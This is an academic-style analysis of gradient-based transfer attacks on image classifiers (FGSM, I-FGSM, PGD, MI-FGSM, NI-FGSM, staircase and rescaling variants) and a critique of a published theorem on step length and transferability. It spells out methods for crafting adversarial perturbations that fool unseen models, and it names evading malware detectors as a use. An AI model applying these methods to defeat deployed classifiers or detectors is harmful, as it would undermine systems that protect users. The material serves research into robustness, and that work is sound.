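# Step length, oscillation and the transferability of gradient-based adversarial attacks

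## How a transfer attack builds its perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, the alteration, or perturbation, is usually a pattern of noise over the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, which researchers call transferability.

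In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to one classifier, the surrogate model, and uses it to compute the perturbation. The attacker then submits the perturbed image to another classifier, the victim model, which they have never queried. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 attacks by what the attacker knows and may do, and they rank this setting as the most challenging. Their example is malware that has to get past a detector its author cannot test against. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe an attacker who knows that the inputs are pixels but doesn't know the victim's training data or what type of classifier it is. This attacker gathers similar data and trains a surrogate on it. Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually use a published network such as ResNet-50 as the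 surrogate instead of training one.

The attacker can test an image on the surrogate model as often as they like, but without queries to the victim model, they can't check whether the image fools it too.

### The problem the attack solves

A classifier's loss $J(x,y)$ measures how badly it does on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, so raising the loss means lowering that probability. The attack looks for the image with the highest loss among all those close to the original. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write this as

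$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most of this literature uses $\epsilon = 16/255$, which lets each pixel value change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The problem as written is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class.

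In this formula, $J$ is the surrogate's loss. The optimization problem does not involve the victim model, so even a perfect solution is not guaranteed to fool the victim.

All the attacks below use the gradient $\nabla_x J$ to increase the loss $J$. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's parameters, but these attacks keep the parameters fixed and change the pixels.

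### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by $+1$ or $-1$. It is used because the attack limits each pixel's change separately. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, the total gain would be the sum over pixels of the change times the gradient entry, so the best perturbation would move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, however small its gradient entry. The gain would then be $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is why a small $\epsilon$ can do so much damage. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, a linear model's output shifts by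 $\epsilon m n$, and $n$ is very large for an image.

Real networks are not linear over a distance of 16 pixel levels, and the single step misses accordingly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated it with a shorter step length $\alpha$, computing a fresh gradient each time. The result is the iterated sign attack, I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}.$$

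Clipping keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value $x_i$ and within the 0–255 scale. It replaces $x'_i$ with $\min\{255,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$, the nearest permitted value.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) comes from work on defending networks by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the form most later papers use, it is I-FGSM with a random starting point:

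$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\epsilon,\epsilon], \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest point in the permitted region. Under a per-pixel limit, this is the same as clipping. The random start lets repeated runs search different parts of the region and end at different maxima.

I-FGSM has no memory. Each step follows the current gradient's sign and discards everything before it. Dong and colleagues thought this greedy climbing led to poor local maxima peculiar to the surrogate, and added momentum to steady the direction and carry the example past them. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients, starting from $g_0 = 0$:

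$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}.$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept. At $\mu = 1$, the usual value, $g$ is a plain sum. Raw gradients differ a lot in size from one iteration to the next, so each is divided by the sum of its absolute entries (the $\|\cdot\|_1$ in the formula). Without this step, one large gradient could dominate the total. MI-FGSM takes the sign after adding the new gradient, so a pixel with a strongly positive total and a weakly negative new gradient still moves in the positive direction, whereas I-FGSM would move it in the negative direction.

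The last member of the family, NI-FGSM, borrows a refinement of momentum due to the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, first jump ahead along the accumulated direction and measure the gradient there:

$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)\|_1}.$$

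The attack updates the image in the same way as MI-FGSM. The look-ahead is meant to correct the accumulated direction before the attack steps along it, so that the example escapes poor maxima sooner.

Dividing a gradient by its $L_1$ norm makes its absolute entries add up to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the average absolute entry is $1/150{,}528$. If NI-FGSM is implemented as written, its first look-ahead therefore moves a typical pixel by only about $1/150{,}528$ of a step. Dividing by the mean absolute entry instead makes $g$ 150,528 times larger. This changes no sign in MI-FGSM, but it makes NI-FGSM's look-ahead comparable in size to the steps. The two attacks score differently in experiments, which suggests that working code uses something like the second scaling.

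Wang and He (2021) note in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM reduce to I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, and that I-FGSM reduces to FGSM when it runs for a single iteration. They add variance tuning, which corrects each gradient with samples from the neighbourhood of the previous point.

### Step length and iteration count

The attacker chooses two numbers in these formulas, the step length $\alpha$ and the number of iterations $T$. The standard setting is $\epsilon = 16/255$, $\alpha = 1.6/255$ and $T = 10$. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still use it for all the untargeted tests in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks.

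The step length of 1.6 is the budget of 16 divided by 10 steps. Dong and colleagues noted that an iterative attack can stay within the budget if it either clips the image or "simply set[s]" $\alpha = \epsilon/T$. They did the latter, and most later attacks copied it. Ten steps of 1.6 add up to exactly 16, so no pixel can exceed the budget and clipping to it has no effect (unless the run starts from a random point, as in PGD).

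With this step length, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten of its steps go the same way. If one step goes backward, it cancels a forward step, and the pixel finishes at 12.8 instead of 16. In general, a pixel that steps backward $k$ times out of $T$, with $k$ less than half of $T$, ends up using $1 - 2k/T$ of its budget.

Kurakin and colleagues had left more room for backward steps, fixing $\alpha$ at one pixel level and running $\min(\epsilon+4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon)$ iterations. At $\epsilon = 16$ that is 20 iterations, so a pixel could step back twice and still reach the edge. Targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark have far more room, with 300 iterations at the same 1.6/255, so clipping has a real effect there.

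When $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, halving the step length doubles the number of steps. For example, 20 iterations go with a step of 0.8/255, and 100 go with 0.16/255. Shorter steps therefore usually come with more gradient calculations and more chances to adapt to the surrogate. Dong and colleagues varied $T$ from 1 to 10 and described this as a study of the number of iterations. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, reduced $\alpha$ and described this as a study of step length, noting beside their plot that a smaller $\alpha$ needs a larger $T$. Both experiments changed the two quantities together, so we can't tell from either one alone which quantity was responsible for the results.

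A 20-iteration run and a 10-iteration run take different paths from the second gradient onward, so the longer run is not a continuation of the shorter one. After ten of the longer run's twenty steps, no pixel has moved more than half the budget.

### Success rates and convergence

The score for all of this is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial examples that a model $f$ misclassifies:

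$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most experiments use $N = 1{,}000$ ImageNet images. Dong and colleagues kept only images that every model in the test classified correctly before the attack, since an image the victim already misclassified would count as a successful attack.

Average success rates need care when compared across papers, because some include the result on the surrogate itself. Yang and colleagues exclude it, while Wang and colleagues include it, which most raises the averages of attacks that are good at fooling the surrogate. When the surrogate is excluded, leaving twelve other models and defences, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while FGSM's falls only from 30.3% to 28.7%.

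Papers in this field often explain a low ASR by saying that the adversarial examples failed to "converge". The word can refer to at least three different events, which need not happen together.

In the ordinary optimisation sense, an attack converges when the surrogate's loss reaches a maximum, which the attacker can check. Demontis and colleagues stop their attack when an update changes the loss by less than a small threshold, typically after about a hundred iterations. Mądry and colleagues found that the attacked model's loss levelled off much sooner, after a small number of PGD iterations, on handwritten digits and small photographs. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times per picture and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the maxima lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles. The attack can therefore converge to many different maxima that are about equally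 good on the attacked model, but this does not imply that they are equally good on another model. The ten-step attacks have no stopping test and end after ten steps.

Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the victim's loss on an example built on the surrogate, so this loss measures a transfer attack's success. The attacker never sees the victim's loss and follows the surrogate's gradient at every step, so the victim's loss can peak and start to fall while the surrogate's is still rising.

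The success rate can also level off as the attacker allows more iterations. This is a property of a whole set of images, and it can happen at 90% or at 15%. Suya and colleagues agree with earlier advice to run attacks until convergence. They object to comparing attacks at equal iteration counts, because an attack with faster iterations could have run more of them in the same time and scored higher. The advice to run until convergence assumes that more iterations do no harm, but Dong and colleagues found that, under the usual convention, the ASR of I-FGSM on the victim models they tested fell as $T$ rose.

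Iterative attacks almost always fool the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM fooled their ResNet-50 surrogate between 99.6% and 100% of the time, against 49.2% for single-step FGSM. Fooling a model only takes a wrong answer, so these rates don't prove that the surrogate's loss had reached its maximum. The same images can fool other networks far less often. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues recorded a success rate of 98.7% for I-FGSM on the surrogate and an average of 14.6% on five victims. Lin and colleagues compare the surrogate to training data and the victim to test data. In those terms, I-FGSM has a nearly perfect training score and a very low test score.

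Yang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to long steps. They argue that the longer the step, the further the attack falls short of the fastest possible rise in the surrogate's loss within that Euclidean distance, which makes the example transfer poorly. They say that simply shortening the steps also fails, because successive updates then partly reverse one another ("update oscillation") and the example gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss.

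## What "steepest direction" means, and how far a sign step departs from it

Yang and colleagues' argument about long steps depends on what counts as the "steepest" direction. That depends on which model's loss is rising and how the length of a step is measured, and this literature uses the word for three different directions.

The surrogate's loss rises fastest along its gradient, $g$, if step length is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and along $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ if step length is the largest change to any one pixel. The victim's loss rises fastest, in Euclidean terms, along the victim's own gradient, which the attacker cannot compute. An attack can follow one of these three directions exactly and still be far from the other two.

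### Why the sign step is steepest under a per-pixel limit

To a first approximation, a small step $\delta$ changes the surrogate's loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. If each pixel may move by at most $\alpha$, no term in the sum can exceed $\alpha|g_i|$, so the best step, as in FGSM, moves every pixel by the full $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \alpha} \sum_i g_i\delta_i = \alpha\|g\|_1, \qquad \text{at } \delta = \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

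A Euclidean limit $r$ applies to all pixels jointly, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others. The gain is largest when each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient entry, which gives $\delta = r\,g/\|g\|_2$ and a gain of $r\|g\|_2$.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) connects the two cases. For a limit $\sigma$ on the $p$-norm of the step, the best step is

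$$\delta_i = \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{q}}\right)^{1/(p-1)}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

At $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and every magnitude approaches 1, so in the limit only the signs remain.

For a picture with two pixels, a gradient of $g = (3,\,0.1)$ and a limit of 1 on each pixel's change, the sign step $(1, 1)$ gains 3.1. The longest step along the gradient within that limit is $(1,\,0.033)$, which gains 3.003. The sign step points about 43 degrees away from the gradient but gains more because it moves the second pixel by the full amount allowed.

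At equal Euclidean length, a step along the gradient gains more than the sign step. In this example the gradient step is $(1.413,\,0.047)$, which gains 4.245 but moves the first pixel beyond the per-pixel limit. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that comparing steps of equal Euclidean length is right for an iterative attack. The attack must keep each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value by the end, but it doesn't have to keep each move within $\alpha$. At the usual setting of $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 1.6$, a pixel could move by 5 levels in the first iteration and still be within $\epsilon$.

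That is correct for the early iterations. Later, pixels with large gradient entries reach the edge of the budget, and clipping shortens their moves. Cheng and colleagues find this case hard to analyse and argue only qualitatively that the rescaled step still does better, because it stays closer in direction to the gradient. But a step that is closer to the gradient can still gain less. If clipping cuts the step above to $(1,\,0.047)$, it lies within one degree of the gradient and gains 3.005, less than the sign step.

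On an exactly linear loss, ten sign steps take every pixel to the edge of the budget in the right direction, and no permitted perturbation gains more. Ten gradient steps of the same Euclidean length leave the pixels with small gradient entries short of the edge. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the gradient attack achieves about 86% of the sign attack's gain. So if following the gradient more closely helps in practice, the reason must be the curvature of the surrogate's loss or something about the victim model.

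### How large the angle is

The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign has a simple form. For a gradient with $d$ non-zero entries,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2\,\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The cosine equals 1 when all entries have the same absolute value, and it approaches $1/\sqrt d$ when one entry is much larger than the others. For an image with 150,528 values, that lower limit is about 0.0026, which corresponds to an angle of almost 90 degrees. For Gaussian entries, the cosine is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, an angle of about 37 degrees.

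Real gradients are more uneven than that. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, measured an average cosine of 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees, over 1,000 images at the first iteration, using three networks together as the surrogate. A cosine of 0.64 means that a sign step gains 64% of what a gradient step of the same Euclidean length would gain, on a linear loss and before any clipping.

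The step length $\alpha$ does not appear in the formula, so shortening a sign step does not change its angle with the gradient at its starting point. A step of 0.16/255 makes the same angle as a step of 16/255. Long steps may still do harm because the gradient changes as the image changes, and Yang and colleagues' theorem on step length concerns the loss over such finite distances.

### Gradient alignment

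None of this involves the victim yet. Demontis and colleagues bring it in by applying the same linear approximation to the victim's loss. Let $h$ be the victim's gradient, and let the attacker move a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient. The victim's loss then rises by

$$\epsilon\,\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|h\|_2\cos(g,h).$$

An attacker with full access to the victim would follow $h$ and gain $\epsilon\|h\|_2$. The ratio of the two gains is $\cos(g,h)$, the gradient alignment. With an alignment of 0.1, the transfer attack raises the victim's loss a tenth as much as a direct attack of the same size would.

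Demontis and colleagues point out that alignment is only a relative measure. The factor $\|h\|_2$ depends only on the victim, so the loss can increase by very different amounts for two victims that are equally well aligned with the surrogate.

They tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, training surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version (regularisation is a penalty during training that keeps a model simpler). Where the gradients aligned better, the perturbation computed on the surrogate correlated more closely with the one computed on the victim, and the transfer attack came closer to the direct attack in the errors it caused. Both relationships were statistically significant. Strongly regularised surrogates aligned better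 with their victims on average.

This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the setting is very different from ImageNet. The images had 784 pixels, and the attacks followed the gradient rather than its sign. Demontis and colleagues also measured alignment on the unmodified images, but an iterative attack soon moves away from those, and alignment can change as it does.

They note that the definition changes slightly under other limits. For a sign step, the same calculation gives

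$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot h}{\|h\|_1} = \frac{\sum_{\text{agree}}|h_i| - \sum_{\text{disagree}}|h_i|}{\sum_i |h_i|},$$

where "agree" covers the pixels on which the two gradients have the same sign. If those pixels hold 55% of the victim's total absolute gradient, the transfer attack gets 10% of the direct attack's gain. The sizes of the surrogate's entries drop out completely.

Those sizes may carry useful information. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is again $(3,\,0.1)$ and the victim's is $(2,\,-0.5)$. The sign step $(1,1)$ raises the victim's loss by 1.5, while the rescaled gradient step $(1,\,0.033)$ raises it by 1.98, even though the sign step was better on the surrogate. If the victim's second entry were $+0.5$, the sign step would win by 2.5 to 2.02. Rescaling therefore helps if the surrogate's small entries are poor predictors of the victim's signs, which is plausible, since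 a slight difference between the models can flip the sign of a tiny entry.

### How Yang and colleagues measure "actual against steepest"

Yang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 and used VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as the victim. For image $i$ at iteration $t$, they took the cosine between the attack's direction on the surrogate, $g^f_{i,t}$, and the victim's gradient, $g^h_{i,t}$:

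$$\nu = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\big(g^f_{i,t},\,g^h_{i,t}\big).$$

They describe $\nu$ as an average, but the formula doesn't divide by the number of cosines. With 1,000 images and ten iterations, it adds up 10,000 of them. This doesn't change the ranking of attacks that run for the same number of iterations on the same images, but the totals aren't cosines and would grow with $T$.

The "steepest" direction here is the victim's gradient. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't involve a victim, it is a direction of fastest rise in the surrogate's loss. They connect these directions by citing Demontis and colleagues' result that attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients are better aligned. That result justifies $\nu$ as an indicator of transferability, but a high $\nu$ can't confirm a theorem about how well an attack increases the surrogate's loss.

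The measure also differs from gradient alignment as Demontis and colleagues defined it, which compares the two models' raw gradients at one image. Yang and colleagues replace the surrogate's raw gradient with the direction the attack has computed, including any momentum, and track it throughout the run. Each attack visits different images, so its score depends on both how it combines gradients and where it computes them. The formula as written uses the direction before the attack takes its sign, so it leaves out the distortion from the sign function.

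The direction tuning attack (DTA), their own method, scored higher on this measure than I-FGSM and its variants.

### Attacks that keep the gradient's magnitudes

One way to restore any useful information that the sign function discards is to replace $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ with the gradient itself, scaled up to the same Euclidean length. Cheng and colleagues tried this and found that it raised I-FGSM's success rate on ordinarily trained victims by 9.8 percentage points on average across four surrogates. The same change lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on those victims by about one point, but raised it by about three points on victims whose training had included adversarial examples as a defence.

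They attribute the missing gain to accumulated gradients so large that most pixels get clipped. But the method scales every gradient to a fixed length, so the size of the accumulated gradient can't matter. A more likely reason is that momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions, so pixels with large gradient entries reach the edge of the allowed range sooner.

A second version did better, beating I-FGSM by 18.7 points and MI-FGSM by 3.3. It ranks the pixel values by gradient size and scales the gradient so that the value at a chosen rank moves by exactly $\alpha$. At the rank used for ordinary victims, about 45% of pixel values move less than $\alpha$ and the rest move more. With Gaussian entries, this makes the step about 1.7 times as long as a sign step before clipping, so the extra gain comes from both a changed direction and a longer step. Cheng and colleagues chose the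 rank by comparing success rates on victims that they also used in the main test, which probably inflates the result.

The staircase sign method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the order of the gradient entries but not their sizes. At each iteration it sorts the absolute entries into $K$ equally large groups and gives the groups the weights

$$\frac1K,\ \frac3K,\ \dots,\ \frac{2K-1}{K}.$$

Each pixel moves by $\alpha$ times its weight, in the direction of its gradient's sign. The weights average 1, so the average move is still $\alpha$. With the paper's setting of $K=64$ and $\alpha = 1.6$, the moves range from 0.025 to 3.175 pixel levels. In the two-pixel example, $K=2$ gives the step $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which reduces the angle to the gradient from 43 degrees to about 17.

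On real images, the staircase raised the average cosine with the surrogate's gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. Zhang and colleagues did not aim for 1, since a step that matches the surrogate's gradient perfectly may match the victim's less well. To assess transfer, they also measured the cosine between the update computed on three networks and the gradient of a fourth, and found it 37.8% higher on average than with plain signs. This supports the idea that the large entries of the surrogate's gradient are more reliable.

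The success rates follow the pattern Cheng and colleagues found. In untargeted attacks from four surrogates, the staircase added about 9 points to I-FGSM's average on eight victims, but less than 2 points to MI-FGSM's. Momentum sums gradients over several iterations, which may already make the signs of weak entries more reliable and leave less for the weights to correct.

However, momentum doesn't always remove the gain. In targeted attacks on a network left out of the surrogate ensemble, the staircase raised MI-FGSM's success rate only from 3.6% to 3.8%. When the attack still used momentum but also randomly resized and padded the image before each gradient calculation, the staircase raised the success rate from 20.4% to 26.2%.

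### Rescaling and sampling in S-FGRM

Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, combine a different weighting with averaged gradients. Their method, S-FGRM, replaces the sign function with

$$\mathrm{rescale}(g) = c\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g| - \mathrm{mean}(\log_2|g|)}{\mathrm{std}(\log_2|g|)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

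The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The logarithm spreads out the many tiny entries. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts them on a common scale, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. At the usual $c=2$, the weights lie between 0 and 2, as the staircase's do, but computing them requires no sorting.

Han and colleagues give the example $g = (0.8,\,10^{-8})$, which becomes $(1.46,\,0.54)$. This shrinks the ratio between the entries from 80 million to 2.7, although they present it as keeping the entries' relative magnitudes. Any two entries of unequal size would become 1.46 and 0.54. Like the staircase, the method preserves the order of the entries and, roughly, their scale.

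The sampling half modifies the gradient before rescaling. Starting from the current image, the attack makes $N=12$ successive random jumps and computes a gradient after each. It then averages these gradients with the one at the starting image, for 13 in total. Han and colleagues call this depth-first sampling because each jump starts from the previous sample and not from the original point. Rescaling adds almost no computation, but sampling makes each iteration require about 13 times as much.

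Their ablations let us separate the two halves. The table averages their success rates over four surrogates and, for each, the six other networks as victims. Three of the seven networks were adversarially trained.

| Version of the attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM with three input transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 14.7% | 75.4% |
| Rescaling only | 20.5% | – |
| Sampling only, with sign step | 37.6% | 86.6% |
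| Sampling and rescaling | 49.6% | 88.6% |

On the basic attack, rescaling alone adds 5.8 points and sampling alone adds 22.9. Once sampling is in place, rescaling adds another 12 points, about twice what it adds alone. This fits Han and colleagues' explanation that rescaling reacts to small fluctuations in the gradient, which averaging smooths out. But most of the reported improvement comes from sampling, which computes more gradients.

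The second column starts from a much stronger attack, which uses momentum and computes gradients on resized, shifted and dimmed copies of the image. Sampling adds 11.2 points to this attack and rescaling adds only 2. In a separate run of the same kind of attack without sampling, the sign step reached 73.8%, rescaling 76.7% and the staircase 77.0%. Keeping the magnitudes therefore adds about 2 or 3 points to a strong untargeted attack, and the choice of weighting makes little difference.

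The constant $c$ multiplies the whole step, so raising it also makes the steps longer. Han and colleagues raised $c$ from 2 to 5, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and no sampling. The average success rate rose from 82.2% to 83.0% on three ordinary victim models but fell from 60.4% to 46.4% on three adversarially trained ones. They suspect that larger values push more pixels to the clipping limit.

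## What goes wrong when steps are long

Yang and colleagues base the first half of their argument, that long steps hurt, on a theorem about the surrogate's loss. It needs two definitions. Take an image $x$ and every point $x_1$ within a distance $\alpha$ of it, a region they write as $S_x^\alpha$. The "steepest convergence speed" is the highest average rate at which the loss changes between $x$ and any of those points:

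$$V_x^\alpha = \max\left\{\frac{|J(x,y)-J(x_1,y)|}{\|x-x_1\|_2} \;:\; x_1\in S_x^\alpha\right\}.$$

The "convergence speed deviation" is this number minus the Euclidean length of the gradient at $x$:

$$V_x^\alpha - \|\nabla_x J(x,y)\|_2 .$$

The length of the gradient is the rate at which the loss initially rises as the image moves along the gradient. Yang and colleagues treat it as the rate in the direction the attack actually moves. "Convergence" here means only that the surrogate's loss is changing; the loss need not settle at a maximum.

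Theorem 1 then states that for $\alpha_2 > \alpha_1$,

$$V_x^{\alpha_2} - \|\nabla_x J\|_2 \;\ge\; V_x^{\alpha_1} - \|\nabla_x J\|_2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

They conclude from this that a longer step widens the gap between the actual direction and the steepest one, so the adversarial example converges and transfers badly.

### The proof

The proof has four steps.

1. Pick a third radius $\alpha_0$, smaller than the other two and shrinking towards zero. Over such a tiny region the loss is almost linear, so $V_x^{\alpha_0} \approx \|\nabla_x J\|_2$.
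2. The regions are nested: $S_x^{\alpha_0}$ lies inside $S_x^{\alpha_1}$, which lies inside $S_x^{\alpha_2}$.
3. The maximum over a larger set can't be lower than the maximum over a part of it, so $V_x^{\alpha_2} \ge V_x^{\alpha_1} \ge V_x^{\alpha_0}$.
4. The gradient's length at $x$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Subtracting it from all three terms keeps their order and makes the last one approximately zero.

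Strictly, the definition should exclude $x_1 = x$, where the fraction is zero divided by zero, and use a supremum instead of a maximum. With those changes, the theorem is true of any differentiable function. But its conclusion comes entirely from step 3, which uses only the fact that the supremum over a set is at least as large as the supremum over any of its subsets, and no property of neural networks or attacks.

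### What the theorem leaves open

The deviation can be arbitrarily large even when the step is the best one possible. For example, the gradient of $J(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ is 2. The average rate of change between 1 and $x_1$ is $|1 + x_1|$, which is largest at $x_1 = 1+\alpha$, so $V = 2+\alpha$ and the deviation equals $\alpha$. It grows with the step length, as Yang and colleagues would expect. But a step of length $\alpha$ along the gradient lands on $1+\alpha$, and no other point within $\alpha$ of 1 has a higher loss.

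This happens because the definition compares the best average rate over a whole step with the rate at the start of the step. Measuring what a long step loses would require comparing the best point within reach with the point where the attack lands, but the definitions don't include the landing point.

A linear loss has the opposite problem, a deviation of zero at every $\alpha$, because its rate of change along the gradient is the same over every distance. This is consistent with the theorem, whose inequality isn't strict. The deviation stays at zero even for an attack whose sign steps point 50 degrees away from the gradient.

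The absolute value in the definition causes another problem. For $J(x) = -x^2$ at $x = -1$, the gradient is again 2 and the deviation is again $\alpha$, but it occurs at $-1-\alpha$, where the loss is lower than at the start. The "steepest convergence speed" is then the rate at which the loss falls, which is not useful to an attacker who wants to raise it.

Removing the absolute value doesn't fix the argument. The average uphill rate over a distance $s$ is $2 - s$, which never exceeds the initial rate, so the deviation would be zero at every $\alpha$, even though long steps are dangerous here. A step of length 3 overshoots the maximum at 0 and lands on $x = 2$, which lowers the loss from $-1$ to $-4$.

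The theorem's measure of distance also doesn't match the sign step. Yang and colleagues describe $S_x^\alpha$ as a ball of radius $\alpha$ and divide by Euclidean distance, but a sign step of length $\alpha$ moves every pixel value by $\alpha$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the step's Euclidean length is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\alpha$, or about $388\alpha$, so it ends far outside the ball. An easy fix is to replace the ball with a box that limits each pixel value separately, because the box contains the end of the step and boxes nest just as balls do.

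The remaining gaps between the theorem and the conclusion are harder to fill. The theorem doesn't involve angles, so it can't establish that long steps point further from the steepest direction. It doesn't include a victim model, so it doesn't address transfer. It also applies to a single fixed image, whereas attacks with different step lengths soon produce different images.

### Curvature and the error of a long step

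The intuition behind the theorem is still reasonable. A gradient describes the loss at one point, but the attack uses it for a whole step. If the loss curves along the way, the gradient becomes a less accurate guide the further the attack moves from that point.

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, give the mathematics in the form that suits sign steps. They study the training of networks, where the steps change parameters and lower the loss, but the bounds hold for any function whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Suppose that for some constant $C$ and any two images $x$ and $x'$,

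$$\|\nabla J(x') - \nabla J(x)\|_1 \le C\,\|x'-x\|_\infty .$$

$C$ limits the curvature. A sign step of length $\alpha$ changes the gradient's entries by at most $C\alpha$ in total. With the signs turned round for an attack that raises the loss, and $g$ for the gradient at $x$, their bound becomes

$$J\big(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) \;\ge\; J(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 - \tfrac12 C\alpha^2 .$$

The middle term is the gain the gradient predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can subtract from it. The predicted gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the possible error in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the guaranteed gain is largest at $\alpha = \|g\|_1/C$ and falls to zero at twice that length. Whether a step is too long therefore depends on the gradient and the curvature at that point. Near a maximum of the surrogate's loss, the gradient shrinks and so does the longest step with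 a guaranteed gain, but most attacks keep $\alpha$ fixed.

A version of the earlier two-pixel example shows the error. Let the gain from moving the two pixels by $a$ and $b$ be $3a + 0.1b - 0.1b^2$. The gradient at the start is still $(3,\,0.1)$, but the gain from the second pixel is now largest at $b = 0.5$. A sign step of length 2 should gain 6.2 according to the gradient, but it gains only 5.8 because the second pixel overshoots. Four steps of 0.5 gain 6.025 because the second pixel stops at $b = 0.5$, where its gradient is zero.

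The bound also limits the total error of a run. Under the usual convention the attack takes $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps, each with an error of at most $C\alpha^2/2$, so the errors add up to at most $C\epsilon\alpha/2$. A ten-step attack therefore has a tenth of the worst-case error of a single-step attack. This is a good reason to expect shorter steps to follow the surrogate's loss more closely.

$C$ can be large for images because a sign step moves all the pixels at once. In a real network, each pixel's gradient entry depends on other pixels as well as on that pixel's own value. Without these interactions, the errors would add up pixel by pixel. Balles and colleagues show that the interactions loosen their upper limit on the curvature constant by a factor of up to the number of inputs. They also note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known, even for a single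 matrix of second derivatives.

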